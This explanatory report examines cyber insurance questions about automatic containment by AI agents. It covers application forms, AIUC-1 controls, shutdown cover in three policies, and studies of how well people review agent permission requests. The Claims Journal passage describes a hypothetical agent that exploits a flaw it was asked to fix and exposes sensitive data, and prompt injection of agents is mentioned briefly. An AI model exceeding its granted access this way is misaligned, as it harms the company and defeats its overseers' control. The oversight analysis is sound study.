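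None of the questions in the table covers how often containment affects the wrong machine or how quickly staff release it. The closest is a question in the loss history section of Tokio Marine HCC's form about any unscheduled network outage or interruption of more than four hours in the past three years. If the software wrongly isolated the payroll server from 02:14 to 07:30, a careful applicant would probably declare it. A company that looks better in one section for using automatic containment could therefore look worse in another because the software made mistakes.

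### May the MDR firm act without asking?

MDR vendors describe a tougher question. Blackpoint Cyber's *Why Cyber Insurance Carriers Demand Active Response, Not Just Alerts* (2026) tells applicants to expect insurers to ask whether their security provider can isolate infected machines "without prior approval", and warns that those who answer "no" are likely to have trouble getting adequate cover. Blackpoint does not name an insurer or cite a form, and it sells the service that would let a company answer "yes". No insurer's published form appears to contain this wording.

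The closest match is a question on At-Bay's form, "is third party intervention allowed or is prior consent required?" At-Bay offers "yes" and "no" as answers to this either-or question and asks for details after a "no". A "no" presumably means that the MDR firm needs prior consent. Nothing on the form suggests that an applicant whose MDR firm needs consent will pay more or be turned away.

Applicants can usually find the answer in their MDR contract. A Sophos customer who requires consent but has ticked the box for unanswered calls fits neither description and should explain the arrangement in the space for details.

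At-Bay has its own commercial interest because it also sells an MDR service. According to At-Bay's *Stance MDR Broker FAQ* (2023), the MDR team will not tell the claims team about an incident it detects, and customers must still notify the claims team themselves. This separation protects customers who fear that every alert will count against them. It also means that when At-Bay's analysts isolate a customer's server, the customer has not yet reported the incident to its insurer.

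### Do faster responders claim less?

Sophos' *Optimize Your Cyber Insurance Position* reports that organisations using managed detection and response (MDR) claim 97.5% less on average than those with endpoint protection alone, $75,000 against $3 million. The figure comes from Sophos' own research, and Sophos sells MDR. The same page also promotes insurance plans reserved for its MDR customers.

The percentage follows from the two averages, but it measures the effect of MDR only if the two groups were otherwise alike. Companies that buy MDR may also have better backups or fewer old systems. A few huge claims can also dominate an average. For example, nine claims of $75,000 and one of about $29 million average $3 million, although nine of the ten companies lost no more than a typical MDR customer.

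Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not show who should approve containment. MDR customers get faster isolation, but they also get better detection and analysts who work at night, and some still require the provider to get their consent before it acts. A useful study would compare claims from MDR customers who require consent with claims from those who don't, but no insurer seems to have published one.

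Blackpoint's figures are even weaker. It contrasts a $5,000 clean-up after an active response with a $4.4 million claim after an unread alert. The $4.4 million is IBM's average cost of a data breach, which isn't the same as an insurance payout, and Blackpoint gives no source for the $5,000.

State of AI's *What Your Cyber Insurer Now Asks About AI* (2026), a consultant's guide, reports that the broker Marsh McLennan found that organisations with tested incident response plans were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. This effect is much smaller than the one Sophos reports, and a tested plan can include either automatic isolation or prior approval.

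FinTech Global's *Why autonomous AI could void your cyber insurance in 2026*, which summarises the views of the compliance consultancy ACA Group, reports premium cuts of 20% to 50% for firms that combine AI-based threat detection with EDR and strong login checks. Insurers offer such discounts because they expect lower losses or want to win the customer, so the discounts, though sometimes cited as proof, do not show that losses actually fell.

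Faster containment very probably reduces ransomware losses, but the savings from removing the approval step are unknown and depend on how long a company's approvals take.

### Questions about AI agents

Insurers have had little time to develop questions about AI agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, says that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy language, and that the risk is hard to price because there is little claims data. QBE's global head of cyber, Serene Davis, calls AI a "risk amplifier" rather than a fundamentally new cyber risk. An insurer with this view has less reason to write a separate questionnaire. Tokio Marine HCC's January 2026 form has no question about AI agents.

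Insurers will first ask many companies for an inventory of their AI. In *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026), Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora says that insurers now ask about rules for using AI, lists of AI assets and risk evaluations for integrated platforms, though he names no insurers. One blind spot he describes is that vendors add AI features to products a company has already approved. This matters particularly for a SOC. A company might truthfully declare in January that it runs no AI agents, then find in June that an update has added one to its EDR product.

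According to FinTech Global, underwriters increasingly expect a clear map of human oversight, along with adversarial tests of any system that can act on live data. Snape's *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* reports that CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, sees them looking for safeguards that apply before agents take high-impact actions such as deleting data or changing systems. Isolating a payroll server could easily count as high-impact. But the safeguard could be an exclusion list or an hourly limit on isolations rather than approval by a person.

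Hurley's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* contains the clearest statement from an insurer. In it, Michael Phillips, Coalition's head of cyber portfolio underwriting, puts "human-in-the-loop oversight" first on a list of ten controls that reduce AI risk. Phillips offered the list as advice and did not call any of the ten a condition of cover. In the same article, Adam Tyra of At-Bay says that the insurer's policies deliberately contain nothing specific to AI, because cover depends on whether the customer had a loss. So although At-Bay asks whether an MDR firm needs consent, it has no special terms for a customer that uses an AI agent.

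State of AI reports that, according to the broker WTW, underwriters generally support a human in the loop for critical AI decisions and may make it a binding condition of the policy. The guide lists where they expect human review: employment decisions, customer-facing content, financial calculations, regulated filings and legal advice. Containment is not on the list, though in rare cases an account lock might last long enough to count as an employment decision.

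Stopping an AI agent gets less attention, but State of AI cites the identity-security vendor CyberArk as saying that insurers ask whether a company has a rapid shutdown process for an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Many companies would struggle to answer. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

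A good reply to an insurer that asks how quickly a containment agent can be shut down would give the time the shutdown took in the last test, name the people allowed to order it, and describe how the SOC isolates machines without the agent. The insurer needs more than the shutdown time because a person or another system has to take over if the agent stops in the middle of an attack.

None of these accounts mentions a question specifically about defensive agents. Claims Journal comes closest, with a hypothetical case in which a company gives an agent network access to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. Insurers might struggle to classify the loss because there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start. A containment agent that shuts down half the company would raise a similar problem, and how the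 loss is classified affects whether the policy pays.

### Answering both sets of questions

Suppose the payroll company has to say on one form whether its EDR contains threats automatically, and on another whether a person oversees its AI agents' high-impact actions. If it makes the agent wait for approval in every case, it has to answer "no" to the first question. If it lets the agent isolate anything without approval, its answer to the second looks bad.

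Whether an agent can satisfy both forms on the same machine depends on what the underwriter means by "human in the loop". If the phrase means that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it, as in Baum and Laux's strict sense, no agent can. Brokers and insurers seem to use it more loosely. An underwriter will probably accept an isolation rule that a named person approved, an analyst who reviews each case and can release the machine, and a tested way to stop the agent. The company can then require prior approval for a short list of critical servers and declare that list on both forms.

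A conventional detector may also fall outside the second form, because it follows a fixed rule and most underwriters who ask about "AI agents" presumably don't mean such tools. But the boundary is unclear, and security vendors blur it further by describing almost every product as AI. A company that calls its tool an agent in its annual report and plain EDR on its insurance form risks a dispute with its insurer.

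Some specialist insurers don't treat human oversight as the default. Phil Dawson of Armilla, which sells cover for AI failures, told TPI Media Group that the whole point of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Such an insurer may give more weight to evidence that the agent works than to evidence that someone watches it.

### AIUC-1, a certificate linked to insurance

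Certification could spare insurers from examining each agent themselves. The best-known such scheme from an insurance business is AIUC-1, built by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared the standard to SOC 2 and argued that insurance gives vendors a reason to improve where voluntary promises and regulation fall short.

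LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version. Several bear on human intervention:

- **C007:** The system automatically flags high-risk outputs so that a person can review them and intervene in time.
- **C009:** People can intervene in real time to deal with harmful or wrong outputs.
- **D003:** Safeguards stop the agent's tool calls from carrying out unauthorised actions or going beyond their intended scope. A tool call is the agent's instruction to another program, such as telling the EDR software to isolate a server.
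- **E004:** Changes to the AI system that need formal approval have a named person in charge, and the organisation records the approvals with supporting evidence.
- **E015:** Logs record what the system did, to support investigations and audits.

None of these five requires a person to approve an isolation before it runs. C007 and C009 require that people can step in, much as Article 14 of the AI Act does. The approvals in E004 are for changes to the system, such as a new language model, not for each action it takes. A vendor could meet all five with an agent that isolates servers by itself, as long as the agent stays within its authorised scope and an analyst can see and reverse the isolations.

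D004 may be more useful to an insurer than any of the five, because it requires an outside party to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The test could reveal that the agent isolates machines on the exclusion list, which approval records would not show. Its value depends on whether the testers used the same model version and permissions as the customer. A certificate for the vendor's agent also can't show whether the customer has anyone on call at 02:14.

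AIUC has an incentive to set a lenient standard, which would attract more vendors, and an incentive to set a strict one, because it shares in the losses when the agents it insures fail. The incentive to be strict works only for agents it covers, and only once losses are frequent enough to hurt. The cover sold so far seems to be for other kinds of agent. AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* describes a voice-agent policy that AIUC-1 certification made possible.

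A draft requirement from HITRUST, a US certification body best known in healthcare, is similar. The application's design must let operators evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them, and intervene in actions the model starts "if deemed necessary". Again, operators must be able to intervene but need not approve every action. The requirement has no evident link to any insurer's terms.

### When an answer turns out to be wrong

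A wrong answer on the form may have no consequences until the company makes a claim. The insurer then investigates the attack and compares the company's actual systems with what the form said. If the difference is serious enough, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed.

The standard example is *Travelers v. International Control Services* in the US. The policyholder, an Illinois electronics manufacturer, had stated that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that MFA protected the firewall but not the servers. It sued in July 2022 (the vendor Prelude Security, which cites the case as a warning, dates it to 2021). The two sides agreed to rescind the policy the following month, so no court decided whether the answer was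 a material misstatement.

A company leaves the same kind of gap if its software isolates workstations but not servers and it answers "yes" to a question about containment without explaining this. If ransomware then encrypts the payroll server while a request waits for approval, the insurer will have reason to question that answer. A company might also make the opposite mistake and declare that a person approves every isolation, because it relied on the name of Defender's "semi" automation levels.

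The forms give insurers a basis for such disputes. AIG Australia warns on its form that a wrong statement of a material fact may entitle the insurer to rescind the contract, refuse a claim or reduce the payment. Tokio Marine HCC requires a director or other senior representative to sign its form and declare, "after inquiry", that the statements are true and will be the basis of the contract. That person may never have seen the EDR settings, so Sahlberg's advice to Hinton that the head of security should typically take part in these discussions makes sense.

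Settings can also change after the company signs. An applicant to Tokio Marine HCC who answers "yes" on MFA promises to keep it in place for the whole policy period. The form contains no such promise about automatic containment. If a bad false alarm leads a company to require human approval before containment, it may therefore not have broken any promise on the form, though it may have to report a change that increases the risk under the policy or national law.

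The Travelers case could end differently in Europe, because each country has its own insurance contract law. Under Germany's Insurance Contract Act, an insurer that withdraws after a loss generally still has to pay if the misstated fact did not affect the loss or the amount due, unless the policyholder acted fraudulently. For example, a wrong answer about servers would matter little if the attack involved only laptops. In the UK, the Insurance Act 2015 greatly weakened "basis of the contract" clauses, and an insurer that would only have charged a higher premium if it had known the truth can usually only reduce the payment in proportion.

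### Confident companies and their incidents

The Travelers case concerned a fact that the company could have checked. Companies often have to answer questions about oversight with a judgement instead, such as whether they have their agents under control. A survey by RSA, which sells login and identity security, suggests that such judgements are poor evidence.

The survey company Centiment questioned 2,551 security and technology leaders in nine countries for RSA between 17 September and 17 October 2026. All worked at organisations with at least 2,500 employees, and none were told who was paying for the survey. Of those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident related to an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA's *2027 ID IQ Report* concludes that "a self-assessment is not evidence" (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *The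 Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents*).

RSA suggests that companies that suffered an incident may have invested in better controls and become more confident as a result, or that their confidence may exceed their actual control. Companies that monitor their agents more closely might also notice more incidents. The number of agents probably matters too, because the incident rate was 65% at organisations with more than 10,000 agents and 19% at those with fewer than 100. If companies with many agents also tend to be more confident, that might explain most of the link between confidence and incidents.

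RSA defined neither "AI agent" nor "security incident" in its survey and set no time limit. Its chief executive, Greg Nelson, acknowledged to Hinton that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot. The survey also didn't ask about insurance or containment. It supports the modest conclusion that an underwriter shouldn't give a discount for confidence alone, but it doesn't show that confident companies are worse risks.

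The questions about speed are better than many of those about oversight because they have factual answers. An engineer can look up the answer to "Is the tool configured to automatically isolate or block activity?", and an investigator can check it later. Answering "Do you have adequate human oversight of AI?" requires the applicant to judge what is adequate. An insurer can't easily check either answer from outside. Tokio Marine HCC's applicants agree to scans of their internet-facing systems, but such a scan won't normally show whether the EDR software waits for human approval before acting.

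Nelson wants underwriters to ask for evidence instead, including a tested time for revoking an agent's access, ideally under an hour. Only 21.4% of the organisations in the survey said they could completely revoke a compromised agent's access within an hour, and 27% said they needed more than a day. Even an hour is long for a containment agent, because an intruder who took control of one could isolate hundreds of machines before anyone revoked its access.

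The list also includes an inventory in which every agent has a named human owner, activity logs for each agent, and proof that its permissions fit its task. These would help an insurer whether or not a person approves each isolation. For the remaining item, Nelson wants records showing that a named person approved high-impact actions using phishing-resistant MFA, a kind of product that RSA sells. The MFA check would prove only who gave the approval. If isolating a server counts as high-impact, a company would need prior approval for each isolation to produce these records, and would then have to explain to Chubb or Tokio Marine HCC why its servers don't isolate automatically.

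## Will a policy pay when the containment itself stops the business?

A cyber policy will probably pay if the attack was real, the policy covers deliberate shutdowns and the outage lasts longer than a waiting period of several hours. Cover is much less certain if the isolation was unnecessary. Three published UK and US policies do not require a named person at the company to approve a shutdown, but one of them requires the insurer's prior consent.

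### What the cover pays for

Business-interruption cover replaces income a company loses while its systems are down. In a cyber policy, it usually pays the net profit the company would have earned plus continuing running costs, such as wages. According to Claims Journal, it is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim.

The insured loss is smaller than the lost sales. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* explains that the insurer does not count sales that are only delayed, or costs that stop when sales stop, such as the cost of the goods. If a customer finds an online shop offline at night and orders the next morning, the shop therefore has no insured loss from that sale.

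The outage must also last longer than a waiting period, for example eight hours. If an analyst releases the payroll server at 07:30, after just over five hours of isolation, the policy pays nothing, whatever the cause. A company that reviews its isolations every morning will bear the cost of most mistaken isolations itself.

Voluntary shutdown cover insures income lost when a policyholder deliberately switches systems off to limit an attack. Marsh's *Voluntary Shutdown* (2017) links demand for this cover to that year's WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, when several companies took their own systems offline to stop the malware from spreading. Most cyber policies did not mention this situation, and many could be read as covering only outages caused by the attack. Marsh, an insurance broker, was promoting its own policy, which expressly covered voluntary shutdowns.

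Some policy wordings still have no clause covering deliberate shutdowns. Beazley's published definitions cover interruptions caused by a security breach or by an "unintentional and unplanned" system failure. A policyholder that shut down its own systems would have to argue that the intruder caused the interruption.

National law may help where a policy doesn't address shutdowns caused by containment. Germany's Insurance Contract Act requires policyholders to limit a loss where they can, and requires insurers to reimburse expenses that the policyholder could reasonably consider necessary for this, even if the attempt failed. It is less clear whether income lost through a shutdown counts as such an expense.

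### Three wordings compared

The Corvus form is a US policy that combines cyber cover with professional liability for technology companies. The Coalition policy insured an English town council for the year to June 2026. Zurich's *Cyber Solution Policy* is a UK form. Insurers in EU countries may use different wording, but a company there can check its own policy for the same points.

| | Corvus | Coalition | Zurich |
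|---|---|---|---|
| Action covered | "Reasonable and necessary intentional shutdown" | Disruption or voluntary shutdown | Voluntary shutdown |
| Who must decide | Not specified | The policyholder, which includes its executives and staff | Not specified |
| Insurer's consent to the shutdown | Not required | Required beforehand | Not required |
| Purpose | To mitigate or avoid loss from a security breach, privacy breach or extortion | To mitigate a loss the policy covers | To minimise, avoid or mitigate a security event |
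| Hours that count | Those after the waiting period | Apparently all of them, once the outage exceeds the waiting period | Those after the waiting period |

Corvus does not define "reasonable and necessary". An insurer would presumably ask whether a competent security team would have done the same, and whether a narrower step would have been enough. If disabling one account would have stopped the intruder, taking the whole order system offline was arguably unnecessary. It would be fair to judge the shutdown by what the company could know at 02:14, but the wording does not settle that, and the insurer will know much more when it assesses the claim. Zurich's clause has no such test, although the interruption must arise directly from a security or privacy event.

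Coalition's wording requires consent from the insurers behind the policy, and an analyst's approval does not replace it. The council's policy has three insurers, and Coalition handles claims for them. At 02:14 the company would have to reach someone with authority to consent while the ransomware spread. None of the laws or audit criteria impose such a strict form of prior approval, and the requirement conflicts with application forms that favour automatic containment.

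A company may be able to avoid the delay by asking the insurer to consent to its isolation rule when it buys the policy. This clause does not expressly require consent for each shutdown. Unlike several other clauses in the policy, it also does not require written consent, though it would be wise to get the insurer's answer in writing.

The policies also differ on shutdowns that an authority orders. Zurich's policy counts a shutdown ordered in regulatory or GDPR proceedings as an interruption, while Coalition's excludes losses from a court order or demand that requires a shutdown.

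### A 20-hour outage

Suppose an agent isolates an online retailer's order server at 02:14 and staff reconnect it at 22:14. Sales stop for 20 hours, and each hour costs the retailer €40,000 in lost profit and continuing costs. The policy has an eight-hour waiting period and counts only the hours after it. If the policy covers the event, the insurer owes, before any deductible,

(20 − 8) × €40,000 = €480,000.

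If the policy does not cover the event, the insurer owes nothing and the retailer bears the whole €800,000.

If the €40,000 were turnover and the retailer saved €25,000 an hour by not having to buy goods, the insured loss would be €15,000 an hour and the payment €180,000.

The Corvus and Zurich policies count the hours as in the formula. Coalition's indemnity period starts when the outage does, so if an outage lasts more than eight hours, the policy seems to cover the first eight too. The retailer could then claim €800,000, minus the share it has agreed to bear, if its policy limit were high enough (the town council's was £250,000).

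Coalition's indemnity period also ends when the interruption could have ended if the policyholder had acted with "due diligence and dispatch". If an analyst could have spotted at 07:30 that an isolation was a mistake, but nobody looked until the evening, the insurer could refuse to pay for the hours after 07:30. The clause doesn't mention human review, but it gives policyholders a strong financial reason to check automatic isolations promptly.

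### Did the company intend what its agent did?

The retailer could receive €480,000 or nothing, depending on the answer. No court appears to have ruled on how these clauses apply to an AI agent, so any answer is an interpretation of the wording.

In the simplest case, ransomware is already encrypting the order server when the agent isolates it. The attack would have stopped sales anyway, and all three policies cover interruptions that an attack causes. The shutdown clauses matter more when the agent isolates a healthy machine as a precaution.

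A pre-authorised rule is good evidence that the company intended such an isolation. A building owner who installs sprinklers intends them to run in a fire, even though nobody decides to open the valves at the time. Similarly, a retailer that approved a rule in March to isolate servers near an infected machine intended the isolation the rule triggered in June. The rule may also help to show that the action was reasonable, because the retailer weighed the likely cost beforehand.

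A shutdown is harder to classify when the agent plans its own response. If the retailer told it only to stop attacks and it disconnects every warehouse, the insurer could argue that nobody at the company intended that shutdown. The retailer could reply that it deliberately gave the agent this power. That reply fails if the agent exceeded its limits, for instance by isolating a server on the exclusion list.

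Approval by a named officer would be the clearest evidence of intent, but none of the three policies requires it. Corvus does require a member of its "control group", which includes the chief executive and the head of information security, to be the first to discover the event, but that condition does not cover who decides on the shutdown.

Coalition's policy covers a shutdown "by you". The definition of "you" includes individual contractors under the company's direct supervision, but not an MDR firm. The insurer might therefore object when the firm's analysts isolate a server, even if the customer authorised them to. The Corvus and Zurich clauses do not specify who must carry out the shutdown.

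Isolation also may not count as a shutdown, because an isolated server keeps running. Coalition's clause avoids the problem because it also covers "disruption". Under the other two clauses, the policyholder could argue that a server nobody can reach is shut down for business purposes. An insurer would have a weak case for refusing to pay on this ground alone, but the policyholder can remove the doubt by having the word "isolation" added to the policy.

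### When there was no attack

A shutdown caused by a false alarm is harder to claim under the shutdown clauses, because they cover action against an attack or the loss an attack would cause. The company would probably have to claim for a system failure or an error instead, and a person's approval of the shutdown can help or harm that claim depending on the policy.

Corvus covers an "unintentional or unplanned" outage that results from one of four listed causes. The most relevant is an error in operating the company's systems by an employee, who must be a natural person, or by a member of the control group. An engineer's badly written isolation rule or an analyst's mistaken approval could qualify. If the vendor's model misjudged the evidence and no employee made a mistake, the event may count as neither an intentional shutdown nor a system failure.

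Coalition defines system failure more broadly, to include an "unexpected" disruption. A needless isolation by the agent fits that definition, and the company would not need the insurer's consent. But if an analyst approved the isolation, the insurer could call it a voluntary shutdown, which requires its consent. Coalition also excludes design failures in third-party software from system failure, so it could argue that a detector that mistakes routine encryption for ransomware is badly designed.

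Zurich's system failure cover excludes voluntary shutdowns, but the same optional part of the policy covers administrative errors, including mistakes by the policyholder or its IT service provider in programming or operating computer systems. That could cover a faulty rule, an analyst's mistaken approval or an MDR firm's error. Of the three policies, Zurich's probably depends least on whether a person approved the containment.

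Employees should not let these differences affect whether they approve an isolation, since the best decision for security is rarely the one that fits a policy definition. Before renewal, the company can ask its insurer how the policy treats an isolation that software carried out needlessly, and have the answer added to the contract.

### How insurers are revising their policies

*What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports an industry finding that most insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in policies not designed for autonomous systems. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, insurers now reviewing their policy language are mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI, and only some are discussing exclusions.

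QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it is developing new cover. It is unclear from either statement whether a policy would pay when an automated tool isolates systems needlessly and there is no attacker.

Coalition's AI endorsement, an addition to the council's policy, has the same limitation. It extends the definition of "security failure" to include failures caused by AI, including through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that mislead a model. It could cover an intruder who tricks the agent into isolating the order server, but a mistake the agent makes without being tricked is harder to describe as a failure of security.

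Reuters found that some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as a non-cyber event. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* suggests that such a loss may look more like an operational or professional-liability loss. If a company pre-authorises containment under a narrow rule, the rule helps it prove that it intended an isolation during a real attack, but after a false alarm the same rule helps the insurer argue that the system worked as designed.

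Insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. Security software can cause such losses, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in July 2024 when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An update that made a widely used security agent isolate healthy servers could stop thousands of businesses at the same time, and each would claim under its own policy.

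Exclusions have spread further outside cyber insurance. The table draws on *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick that mainly describes the US market. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Line of insurance | Change reported | Containment loss it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Still the most stable source of cover; some insurers add clarifications | The company's own lost income |
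| Technology errors and omissions | Some insurers exclude or decline AI-related errors, while others expressly cover defined risks | A customer sues an MDR firm whose agent wrongly isolated its servers |
| Directors and officers | Several insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions | Shareholders sue directors over an agent that shut down the business |
| Employment practices | Similar broad exclusions | An employee sues after an agent wrongly flags them as a thief |
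| Fiduciary liability | Similar broad exclusions | Members of a company pension scheme sue those who run it after an isolation delays payments |
| Commercial general liability | A standard exclusion for generative AI became available in January 2026 | A wrong isolation in a control network damages equipment or injures someone |

An approval step is unlikely to keep a claim outside an "absolute" exclusion, because the claim can still arise from the use of AI even if a person accepted the agent's proposal. The general liability exclusion applies only to generative AI, so it should matter more for an agent built on a language model than for a detector that follows fixed rules.

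The changes in other lines of insurance affect the retailer even if its cyber policy stays the same. If the cyber insurer rejects the €480,000 claim, the retailer might sue the agent's vendor. The vendor may have capped its liability by contract, and its insurer may have excluded AI errors. Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover through definitions and revised standard forms, so a policy without a visible AI exclusion may still not cover such a loss.

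### Why lawyers may want less in writing

A company that hopes to recover its losses needs evidence, but its lawyers may want to limit what staff write down. A written finding that the SOC ignored three warnings is useful to engineers, but also to anyone suing the company. Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit, and US law gives similar protection to material prepared for litigation.

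Many companies that suspect an attack now call a lawyer before a security firm or their insurer (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, 2022). These lawyers, often known as breach coaches, then coordinate the rest of the response. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods attribute this dominant role partly to lawyers' supposed ability to keep information confidential (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023).

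The 2023 paper draws on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals, according to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. It concludes that lawyers often undermine their clients' long-term security when they try to preserve confidentiality. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that lawyers do this by "limiting and shaping the documentation" that staff and consultants produce. For example, a lawyer might ask investigators for an oral briefing instead of a written report, so the engineers who have to fix the isolation rule have no report to consult.

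Attempts to keep forensic reports privileged don't always succeed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which introduces an interview with two of the researchers, describes the fight as "frequently losing". In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its 2019 data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned similar work even without a lawsuit.

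Insurers often influence the choice of lawyer. Corvus pays for advice on privacy duties after a breach only if it selects the lawyers. Coalition pre-approves the cost of lawyers on its panel, and the council's policy listed four panel firms for breach response. An insurer that also covers lawsuits against the company has its own interest in keeping damaging documents out of court.

This pressure probably has little effect on the basic approval log. The software creates the entry automatically for operational reasons, usually before anyone calls a lawyer. Privilege protects communications with a lawyer rather than the underlying facts, so forwarding the log to a lawyer does not make it confidential. DORA also requires banks to record their IT incidents, and US courts can penalize a company for deleting logs when a lawsuit is foreseeable.

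The notes around the log are more vulnerable. An analyst might write "approved without checking, too many alerts", which would be useful to the head of the SOC but embarrassing in court. A lawyer who fears such notes may advise staff to record only the decision and the time. The FAIR Institute says that lawyers also influence ongoing risk assessments, so the pressure could extend to an annual study of needless isolations. But Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure the effect on approval logs, and its extent is unknown.

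The effect may also be weaker in the EU, because most member states do not let parties to a lawsuit demand documents as broadly as US courts do. European companies with US customers or investors still have reason to worry. When personal data is involved, the GDPR requires a company to document the facts of a breach, its effects and the remedial action, even if its lawyers would prefer not to have a written record.

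Morgan Lewis advises companies to preserve logs of an autonomous system's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of human approvals, because insurance cover will depend on the facts. To claim €480,000 under a policy like Corvus', the retailer has to show that isolating the order server was reasonable and necessary. A log entry with only a name and "approved, 02:16" would not show that, so the retailer also needs the evidence that the agent or the analyst had at the time.

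## Do the people who approve security actions review them?

Some approvers clearly do review security actions, but very few figures have been published on how analysts approve containment. In the closest field study, analysts at one university deleted about half of the actions that an AI assistant may have recommended. Research on coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and ask permission to run commands, is more discouraging. In the largest experiment, people caught about one in seven planted dangerous commands. Approval rates alone can't show whether people review requests, because careful and careless reviewers can approve the same share.

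### What analysts do with an AI's advice

To answer this directly, researchers would need a log of containment requests, the time each analyst spent on them, and an independent judgement of which requests were wrong. Vendors and MDR firms presumably hold the first two but rarely publish them. The gap extends beyond security. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on human oversight of AI as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

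Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) come closest in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. During a 14-month study, two of them worked as analysts in the SOC of a large university. The team built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report, and compared its drafts with the reports that six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets between April and July 2026.

The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%) but kept its verdict on only 72 (67%). They kept its recommendation on 74 tickets, but on 38 of those the assistant had called the alert benign, so there was no action to delete. On the 70 tickets where the draft did recommend an action, analysts deleted it 34 times (49%).

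These analysts reviewed the assistant's drafts instead of signing whatever it produced. One asked where a suspicious domain in a draft had come from. The assistant had invented it. The analysts also often had information that the assistant lacked. For example, they knew that students at the university regularly set up a type of network tunnel that the assistant could not confidently assess.

But nobody independently checked whether the analysts were right, and every change they made to the recommended actions meant doing less. An analyst who deleted recommendations to save work would have produced similar figures. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and they used it at their own risk because the SOC had not officially adopted it, which probably made them more cautious. Most importantly, the assistant could only read data, so nobody in the study approved an isolation.

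Before filing the reports on 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain, so a later reader would see a firmer conclusion than the assistant had reached.

Practitioners worry about weak reviews. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from SOCs at 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance ranked highest in almost all the interviews. A SOC manager said that people skip the review because the tool works well, "and then they skip it again and again". A few participants admitted that they don't always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and a weaker sense of responsibility when an AI shares the decision.

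Interviews can't show how often this happens. One analyst in the same study also thought acting late was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) also provides a little evidence about supervision after the fact. In its simulated SOC, an AI agent isolated machines and blocked addresses while analysts watched and reversed some unintended blocks.

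### Permission requests from coding agents

Developers who use coding agents are the closest well-studied group to people who approve security actions. The agent stops before it runs a command, and the developer accepts or refuses it. A bad command can delete data within a second. The comparison with containment is imperfect, because a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day and often risks only their own files.

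Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users approve them carelessly.

The newer post describes a more informative experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a second AI model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

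Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where deleting a file had no consequences for them, so they had less reason to read each request than an analyst who would have to explain a payroll outage the next morning. Still, the artificial setting doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout the session.

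The automatic check also misses problems. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic says the check is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and a payroll server is high-stakes infrastructure.

Developers' own accounts are consistent with the experiment. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

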